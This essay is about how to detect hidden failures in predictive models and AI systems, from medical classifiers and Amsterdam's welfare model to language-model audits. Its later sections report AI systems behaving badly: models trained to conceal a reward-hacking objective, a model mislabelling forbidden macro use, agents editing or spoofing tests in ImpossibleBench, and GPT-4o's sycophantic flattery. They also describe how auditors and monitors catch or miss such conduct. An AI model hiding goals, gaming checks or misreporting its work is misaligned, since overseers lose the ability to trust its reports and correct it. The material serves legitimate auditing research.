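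About 80 percent of the cases had a chest drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because a drain is the treatment, the network did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. As in the pneumonia study, treatment had made the data misleading, but this test set included enough untreated patients to reveal the failure once somebody checked them separately.

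A more systematic method is to list the important kinds of case in advance and label each case by kind. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip fracture detection model with a near-perfect AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1 percent of 643 fractures but only 90 percent of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6 percent of all the fractures but about a third of those the model missed. This method takes a lot of expert time, and it cannot find kinds of case that the experts leave off the list.

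Software can search for groups, or *slices*, where a model fails. For data in tables, Slice Finder tries combinations of features and uses significance tests to find those where the model does badly (*CASPER*, 2026). For images, many methods group cases that look similar in the model's internal representation, then look for groups with high error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the pneumothorax cases. Drains appeared in 84 percent of cases in the group with few errors and 17 percent in the group with many, so a person comparing the two would probably have spotted the pattern. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the kinds of case they already knew about.

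*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason why such methods can miss failures. Training encourages a network to ignore details that are irrelevant to the label, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. Those details may then be hard to find in the network's internal representation, even if they affect its accuracy.

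Searching also produces false alarms. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10 percent everywhere and a program examines 1,000 slices of 50 cases each. By chance, about three slices will have error rates of 24 percent or more, and the program will report those. Anyone who finds a failing slice should therefore test it on new cases.

People can also misread what the software finds. In a user study, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that people shown the same slice gave different explanations of what was wrong. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images of that description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites similar evidence. For instance, the software might find a set of failures that are mostly night photographs, although the model does well on night photographs in general.

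There is little good evidence on how often these tools find unknown problems in practice. Researchers usually test them on known failures, and *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that most existing benchmarks use simplified misleading patterns. The tools are best used to suggest groups for a proper subgroup check.

### Calibrating for millions of groups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a different approach, *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated for a very large family of groups at once. Ordinary calibration offers weak protection. Suppose half the people in a community repay loans 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent of the time. A model that gives everyone a 60 percent chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated for the community. But a bank that lends only to people whose predicted chance is above 80 percent will refuse all of them, including the reliable half.

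Let *x*ᵢ be the model's prediction for person *i*, and let *p*ᵢ be the true probability of the outcome given everything in the data about that person. The model is multicalibrated, with tolerance α, if for every group *S* in the family and every predicted value *v*,

|*v* − average of *p*ᵢ over the members of *S* with *x*ᵢ = *v*| ≤ α

The full definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group. The family can include every sufficiently large group that a simple rule can pick out. With 46 yes-or-no features, rules that combine four of them define about 2.6 million overlapping groups. If one of these rules identifies the reliable borrowers, the model can no longer give them all 60 percent.

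The training method starts with any model and looks for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance. It shifts those predictions to match the average outcome and repeats until it finds no more such cases. Each correction reduces the model's overall squared error, so the process must end, and the final model is at least as accurate as the first. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so the method can handle millions of them.

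*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that the number of records needed for multicalibration grows at least roughly with the cube of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many. With earlier algorithms designed to run efficiently, it took at least 128 times as many. The paper also shows that measuring how far an existing model is from multicalibration can require more computation than training a multicalibrated one, which is a problem for outside auditors.

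Developers have begun to use multicalibration. *MCGrad* (2025) presents a version for very large online systems. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) reports that such methods work well in practice and don't need anyone to list the groups, although researchers don't yet fully understand why they work. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) shows that the extra step is not always necessary. In its experiments, an ordinary model was already close to multicalibrated on one dataset, but the extra step reduced the error on the others.

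Multicalibration corrects errors that training introduces, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explicitly leave aside bias that is already in the data. In the invented asthma figures, the true probability for asthmatics in the data is 6.25 percent, so a multicalibrated model has to predict about that for them. If a doctor spots the problem and raises the prediction to 30 percent by hand, running the multicalibration method on the old records will treat the correction as an error and move the prediction back to 6.25 percent.

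## What can be learned by reading the model?

A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia will object at once, even though the rule passes a calibration check on held-out patients. The Pittsburgh researchers counted on such objections when they chose models that people could inspect over the neural network, and they accepted some loss of accuracy. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to the larger set of pneumonia records with a method intended to produce an inspectable model without that loss.

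### A model made of curves

Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, so an extra year of age adds the same amount to the score whether the patient is 20 or 80. A *generalised additive model* replaces the weight with a curve. Caruana and colleagues also included some terms that depend on two features at once:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the estimated chance of death, *f*ᵢ is the curve for one feature, and *f*ᵢⱼ is a term for a pair of features, which people can read as a coloured map. The left-hand side is the *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving.

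The curves come from small decision trees. Each tree splits the range of one feature into a few intervals and raises or lowers the score a little in each. Training goes through the features many times, adding trees that reduce the remaining error. The age curve is the sum of all the trees for age. The program then ranked all 1,035 pairs of the 46 features by how much of the remaining error they could explain and kept ten, giving the model 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues trained the model 100 times on resampled data, averaged the results and drew the spread between them as error bars.

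A doctor could work out a prediction by hand. The baseline score *b*₀ is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 percent. Being under 50 takes off about 0.27, being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more. If an 86-year-old has such a fever and every other term comes to zero, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, and the risk is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^0.85) ≈ 30 percent

A 30-year-old without the fever, again with every other term at zero, has a total of −2.47 and a risk of about 8 percent. Adding one point to the total multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the increase in percentage points depends on the starting risk. One more point raises a 10 percent risk to 23 percent and a 50 percent risk to 73 percent.

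### What the curves showed

The new model reached an AUC of 0.857 on the same 4,352 test patients used in the 1990s. Random forests, which average many decision trees and are hard to read, reached 0.846, and logistic regression reached 0.843. Most of the new model's lead over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of the curves. In the 1990s, medical experts had cut continuous features into ranges by hand (ten for age), and the new model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used those ranges.

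Caruana and colleagues gave no margins of error, and the test set contained only about 470 deaths, so the models' ranking could be partly due to chance. But the case for readable models requires only that they lose little accuracy, and they showed no detectable loss on these records.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s study had not recognised as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted further investigation before anyone changed the terms. Caruana later added heart disease and obstructed airways to the list in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*.

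A curve can show a pattern without showing its cause. The risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the sample. The model also predicts a drop in risk above age 100, which is probably an accident because few patients were that old.

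People who read a model can find only what looks wrong to them, so they will miss a false pattern that agrees with medical opinion. They can also miss a bad label. If the developers of the care-management tool had built it from readable curves, each curve might have been a sensible guide to next year's spending. The curves would not have shown that the mistake was predicting spending at all.

### Editing a term

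Training centres every term so that it averages zero over the training patients. An expert can therefore delete a term without shifting the general level of the predictions, or redraw it by hand.

The choice between deleting a term and redrawing it matters a great deal in the invented asthma records from earlier, where 6.25 percent of asthmatics and 11.3 percent of other patients died, but 30 percent of asthmatics would die in ordinary care. With asthma as the only feature, the asthma term is a step down of 0.65. Deleting it gives everyone a predicted risk of about 10.7 percent (if one patient in ten has asthma), which is far too low for an asthmatic in ordinary care. Redrawing it as a step up of 1.21 gives asthmatics the correct 30 percent.

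However, we know that 1.21 is correct only because the example supplies the 30 percent. A hospital that sends nearly all its asthmatics to intensive care has little data on what happens to them elsewhere, so an expert has to estimate the step. An expert who chose 0.5 would put an asthmatic's risk at 17 percent, and one who chose 2 would put it at 48 percent. Both would agree that asthma is dangerous, but a doctor with one free bed might act differently on the two figures.

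Test data cannot settle the disagreement. The held-out asthmatics mostly survived, so any correct edit makes the model look worse on them.

Editing the asthma term after training is safer than removing the feature and retraining, because retraining would shift part of its effect onto wheezing and other correlated features. But even in a model trained on every feature, the asthma term may not capture the whole pattern. An asthmatic who also has chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain gets three reductions in risk, and correcting the asthma term leaves the other two in place. The old asthma term will also return the next time the model is routinely retrained on hospital records, unless somebody repeats the edit.

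These repairs are for doctors. Caruana calls the unedited version a good model for health insurers.

### Thousands of terms

The second half of the 2015 paper applied the same method to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and the model had 4,456 terms. It was about as accurate as the best opaque model tested, with an AUC of 0.78.

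At a minute per term, the pneumonia model takes under an hour to read and the readmission model about 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, or looking at one patient at a time, because usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. They printed the six terms that most raised the risk for each of three patients. One patient, with a predicted risk of 93 percent, had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year.

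Such a list helps a doctor understand a high score, but it is a poor way to find other rules like the asthma one, because a term that wrongly *lowers* a patient's risk appears at the bottom. Someone checking for that kind of error has to read the list from the bottom up and pick patients who have the condition in question.

### Explanations added to opaque models

Additive models suit data in tables, where each column means something. A single pixel of an X-ray doesn't, so developers generally use neural networks for images and add an explanation afterwards. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether such explanations reveal shortcuts, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, covered three kinds:

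- **Feature attribution** marks the parts of the image that most affected the output.
- **Concept activation** measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes.
- **Training point ranking** lists the training examples that most influenced the output.

The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew the right answer. In one set of hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital's tag to every image of a child before puberty. They confirmed that the trained network relied on the tag by adding it to other images and checking that the network's prediction changed. They did the same with a striped pattern and with a blurred background, and repeated the work on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

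When the tester knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, attribution maps highlighted it. The blur was hard to detect even when the tester knew about it. When the tester had only images without the shortcut, none of the three methods reliably identified the flawed network. Attribution maps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not use it.

In a further experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a model before. The table gives the median ratings for a network that relied on a shortcut.

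| What participants saw | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people slightly more cautious, but only those given both a warning and the concept scores rejected the flawed network.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation. In the original measurements, the maps from flawed and sound networks were only weakly similar for three of the four attribution methods, even on images without the tag, so they may have contained a clue. But an engineer checking a single network has no sound copy to compare it with. The user study is stronger evidence because it tested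 what people could do with the explanations, though it covered only one task.

The pneumonia model came with a complete list of its terms, so nobody had to suspect chest pain before finding it.

### The auditing game

A large language model has no such list. It has billions of parameters, and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, mean nothing to a human reader. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether people could still find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to have one, then asked four teams who had not been told about the objective to investigate.

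*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose objective was a form of reward hacking. The model was first trained on text that included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly found in every reward model. Some were harmless, such as a bias towards recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why it did so.

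Three of the four teams found the objective. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) report in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the team that failed had no access to the training data.

Access to the data let an auditor search for passages about reward models and come across the Oxford study. It also helped an auditor use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, each of which people can try to name. The autoencoder in the original game was trained on the same invented documents, so it had a feature for what the teams were looking for.

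Indirect prompting gave weaker clues. The model had learned to keep quiet about its biases when answering as an assistant, but auditors could have it write the *user's* next message instead, or continue a description of the assistant in the third person. The first method revealed something about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples and the second in 11.4 percent. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which used a different model, found that training the model to resist questioning reduced both rates to nearly zero.

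The replication also found one internal feature that became active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. This time, the sparse autoencoder had not been trained on the invented documents. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and nobody tested whether an auditor who did not know the answer would have understood it.

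### Auditing without the training data

The game's result is less encouraging if auditors can win only by searching the data for a written description of the fault, because the developers of a real model are unlikely to have such a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore built a tool that translates activations into ordinary English. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction.

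With the tool, an automated auditor (a language model that investigates another model by itself) could find the cause of the hidden behaviour without access to any training data, whereas sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and found that the tool's description of the model's activations mentioned known biases in reward models. The test somewhat favoured the tool, which started as a copy of the audited model, and that model had trained on the Oxford documents. The tool also had to read the right layer of the network. A version trained on a later layer described individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

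The descriptions also contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated at several points in a text were more likely to be true. They recommend using the tool to form hypotheses and testing them by other means.

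That worked on at least one real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Long before the model wrote any Russian, the descriptions kept referring to the language, as though the user were a native speaker. The researchers therefore looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

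Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this reasoning is the easiest check, but it can omit important information. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then labelled its work macro-free. The tool's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not.

### How often do automated auditors succeed?

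Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Automated auditors can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure their success rate. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single automated auditor solved the March game in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fix on an early idea. Running many auditors in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the auditors, so these results may overstate their ability.

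A test with only one hidden objective is narrow. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them all not to confess. The behaviours included flattery, a bias towards Russian interests, and faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. An automated auditor investigated each model with different tools and could submit ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

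| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked by prompting. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with some models, but on the models trained hardest against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. The "honesty" tool did the most harm because it made models admit to faults they did not have, so the auditor followed false leads.

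The auditor often failed to use helpful evidence. For a model that hard-coded test results, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable auditor might do better, and the benchmark predates the tool that translates activations into English, so the ranking of internal and external methods could change.

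Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so its success rates do not measure how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a small study at Anthropic that included two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditor cleared both and identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. But those three had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, and in AuditBench the training that best taught models to do so also made them the hardest to audit.

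## What can trials before release catch?

A trial shows what a model does on test tasks or real cases before many people depend on it, whereas inspecting the model can suggest what it might do. The simplest trial for a system that takes actions is to watch it work.

### Watch the highest-scoring episodes

A team can sort an agent's episodes by score and watch a few from the top. Those are the best ones to start with, because episodes that use a high-scoring exploit will rank near the top. The average score of OpenAI's boat-racing agent looks like success in a table, but anyone watching the boat circle the lagoon on fire would see at once that it was not racing.

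Watching a model can also show that it earned a good score for the wrong reason. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of the AI safety gridworlds, nine small grid games that researchers published in 2017 to study unsafe behaviour. In one game, a tile on the way to the goal may shut the agent down, and a safe agent neither avoids the tile nor disables it. The model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 for safety, roughly the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. When the game shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

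### Keep a second score out of training

Designers can also score the agent on a second measure that is closer to the intended goal and is not used in training. They can train the agent hard on the proxy, since a weak agent may miss ways to exploit it. If the proxy score keeps rising while the second score stalls or falls, the agent is probably reward hacking.

The second measure can be slow or expensive. A team can afford to have an expert review 50 episodes for a test, but not to use expert review as the reward for millions of episodes.

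Five of the nine gridworlds have both a visible reward and a hidden measure of performance. One of them, Boat Race, is similar to CoastRunners but simpler. The agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score measures its progress around the track. The agent can collect reward by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back off.

Çağatan and Zhao first tested four large models on the games without training them. They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward of four games. The table shows average scores for Boat Race.

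| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, not trained on the game | 9.4 | 12.7 | Often stuck on one arrow |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, not trained on the game | 24.1 | 48.4 | Completed laps |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters), after training | about 22 | about 0 | Stuck on one arrow |

The trained models earned almost as much visible reward as the model that completed laps, and only the hidden score distinguishes them. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the lack of laps to a failure to explore, because the models found the arrow exploit immediately and never tried a lap. But their figures suggest that laps would have added only about 2 points of visible reward, so training would have favoured laps only slightly even if the models had explored thoroughly.

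The table also shows why a team should track how each score changes, not just which is higher. The two scores are on different scales, since a model that completes laps earns about twice as many hidden points as visible ones. All four large models had a higher hidden score than visible reward in this game, including GPT-5-mini, which got stuck. The Qwen2.5 models scored poorly on both before training. During training, their visible reward rose but their hidden score did not.

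In a second game, Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut that loses visible reward only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the shortcut as a fault whether or not the supervisor is there. After training, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although its training stopped early to save money, so the gap between the two scores stayed at about 15 points. A longer memory of past moves, finer-grained feedback on individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration did not remove the problem.

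One objection is that nobody had told the models the goal. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, closing just over half the gap with the best model. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain more of that model's failure than the researchers allow, but not all of it.

### Set tasks that nobody can pass honestly

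A gap between two scores still needs interpreting. A tester can avoid that step by setting tasks that are impossible to pass honestly and counting the passes.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks from two coding benchmarks. Each benchmark task has a written description of what the program should do and tests that check it. The researchers had a language model alter the tests to contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected *f*(2) to equal 4 might expect 5 instead. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The agents could read and edit the tests, but the researchers instructed them not to change any tests, and to stop and report any that looked wrong.

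Zhong and colleagues took 349 tasks for each version from SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from real software projects. They had first discarded any task that the known correct solution, or no change at all, could pass. They took 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter algorithm problems. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they could not check those tasks in the same way.

GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models tested, passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, or three tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote objects that registered as equal to whatever a test compared them with, or functions that counted their calls and changed the answer on the second. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks, perhaps because cheating on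 a hard one still requires understanding a lot of code.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt and on 1 percent with the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change of prompt reduced its rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. When agents could hand a faulty task to a human and stop, the rate fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for OpenAI's o3, but changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1. So the test partly measures how an agent behaves when it keeps failing and can't hand the task over.

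A model that passes an altered test may not always be cheating deliberately. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop database software from using outdated setting names, but an altered test still expected an old one. The model kept the old name working and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this explanation was an excuse or reflected a misunderstanding.

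A second language model monitoring for cheating accepted the justification. Such monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks, where the work can involve many files. Watching episodes is a far less reliable way to catch cheating on tasks like these than in a boat race.

### Silent trials, pilots and randomised trials

Trials of predictive models differ mainly in who acts on the output.

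In a *silent trial*, the model makes predictions for new cases as they arrive, but the people deciding on patients' care never see the predictions, so the trial does not put that care at risk. The team later compares the predictions with what happened. The trial can reveal that the patients have changed since the training data were collected, or that a test result the model relies on arrives too late to be useful.

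The accuracy figures from a silent trial cannot reveal the asthma error, and neither can a test on held-out patients. In both, asthmatics get the same care as those in the training data, so they die as rarely as the model predicts. A list of cases where the model and the doctors disagree would be more useful, because it would include many asthmatics and a doctor could explain why.

In a *staged pilot*, people act on the model's output for a small number of cases, and the team expands the pilot only if the results are good. Suppose a pilot moves 20 asthmatics from intensive to ordinary care because the model rates them as low-risk. The model predicts about one death, but at the true rate of 30 percent (in the invented figures used earlier), the team should expect six. A rule to stop at four deaths would catch the error 89 percent of the time and would wrongly stop a correct model about 3 percent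 of the time. But about five patients would die in the pilot whom intensive care would have saved.

A *randomised trial* can show how outcomes would differ without the model, which a pilot alone doesn't. The trial lets the model influence a randomly chosen group of cases and compares their outcomes with those of the rest. The two groups are alike on average, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce is due to the model.

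Even this can miss the asthma error if the team compares only total deaths. Suppose 1,000 patients have doctors who follow the model and 1,000 have doctors who don't, with 100 asthmatics in each group, and the model changes care only for the asthmatics. About 132 patients die in the first group and 108 in the second. The difference is 2.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2.8, so it could be chance. Among the asthmatics alone, about 30 die in the first group and 6 in the second, and the difference is 24 points with a margin of about 10. The team therefore needs to compare deaths within subgroups too.

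The trial also has to measure the right outcome. If it measured only spending, the pneumonia model would look like a success, because ordinary care is cheaper than intensive care.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's release of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how a trial can repeat the mistake in a reward. The company trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour replies that agree with them.

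The update combined this with other changes, including changes to how the model used more recent data and memories of a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

The tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results, and the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because it gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns.

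The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit this behaviour. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

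The A/B test failed because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether users approved. Only the expert testers, who instead used their own judgement of how the model should behave, noticed signs of a problem.

All this comes from OpenAI, which gave no figures for the A/B test or for how much each change contributed. OpenAI was unusually frank, though, and called its decision to release the update wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy, add an optional early testing phase for some releases, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

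### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a system meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, but was dissatisfied with the results and abandoned it. Investigations can delay payments, and investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

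The city did much of what a careful developer should. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model of the same family as the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records. The model used 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age. However, its training data, 3,400 past investigations, had problems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the label, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas the city's existing process flagged about 7 percent of people.

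The first trial was in effect a silent trial. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they tended to err in the other direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

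The data scientists then reweighted the training data. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to past cases in which the applicant had made serious errors and more weight to cases without them. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city claimed that the model chose cases better than its staff did and treated people more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register.

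The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the months). Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that it covered 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed.

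The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to the project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

Part of the disagreement may come from the lack of a clear comparison. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two. Braun and colleagues say a person reviewed every application alongside the model. The city could have compared the two processes directly by sending a random half of the applications through the old one.

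The pilot may also have been too small to measure bias. Suppose it included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 12 percent of the men and 14.6 percent of the women (invented figures that match the reported relative difference of 22 percent). The gap of 2.6 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points. The same relative difference would be clearer at higher error rates, but Lighthouse Reports gives no margins. It acknowledges another weakness in its analysis. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests, which did not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results.

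The model had learned from data in which most cases deserved investigation, so its threshold for flagging was probably too low for ordinary applicants. That would explain the rise in investigations, and raising the threshold would have been simple, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. The city had made this a condition from the start, so officials had a reason to stop however promising the model looked. OpenAI had set no such condition for sycophancy. But Amsterdam then went back to its old process, in which caseworkers, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases.

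### Why tests wear out

A test is most informative the first time a team uses it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, all with a true error rate of 10 percent, and tests each on the same 500 cases. By luck, the best version will typically have a measured error rate of about 7.5 percent. If the team picks that version and reports that figure, it will overstate the model's quality even without cheating. This is an example of Goodhart's law that arises from how the developers choose a version, not from how the model is trained.

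Repairing a model until it passes a test has the same effect. Amsterdam's reweighted model looked fair on past applications because the city had adjusted it to close the gap found in those same applications. The pilot was its first test on new ones. The adjustment is a good reason to distrust the earlier result, though it may not be why the bias reversed.

Published tests can also become less reliable because their contents can end up in the text that language models train on. Çağatan and Zhao left descriptions of the games out of their prompts in case the models recognised the games and imitated the safe behaviour. The same risk applies to ImpossibleBench. A model trained on its tasks might spot a contradictory test but still cheat elsewhere.

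To keep a measure in reserve, a team can take these steps:

1. Choose a measure that differs in kind from the reward. Another batch of thumbs-up ratings would not have helped OpenAI, whereas a panel asked whether the advice was sound might have.
2. Write down the result that would block the release before anyone sees the scores.
3. Give the test cases to people outside the development team, and have them report only whether the model passed.
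4. Replace the cases after a failure. Once developers know what went wrong and fix it, the old cases mostly show whether they fixed that particular fault.

The last step makes a reserve hard to maintain, since every failed release uses up some of it. OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy will have the same problem if its developers also use them to choose between versions.

### What trials cost, and what skipping them costs

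Trials delay the benefits of a good model, and they cost money. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts Amsterdam's spending at hundreds of thousands of euros for a system the city never adopted.

The ethical problem begins when people act on a doubtful model. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* on Cursor, a Dutch university's news site, points out that you can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If a live trial reveals discrimination, somebody has therefore already been harmed. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included welfare recipients, objected to the whole experiment in March 2022. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment infringed people's fundamental rights. The city removed some features in response, but still ran the pilot.

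Skipping trials can harm far more people. The Pulitzer Center recounts two cases of false fraud accusations. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. A trial might not have prevented either case, but a pilot of 1,600 applications with a rule for when to stop puts far fewer people at risk.

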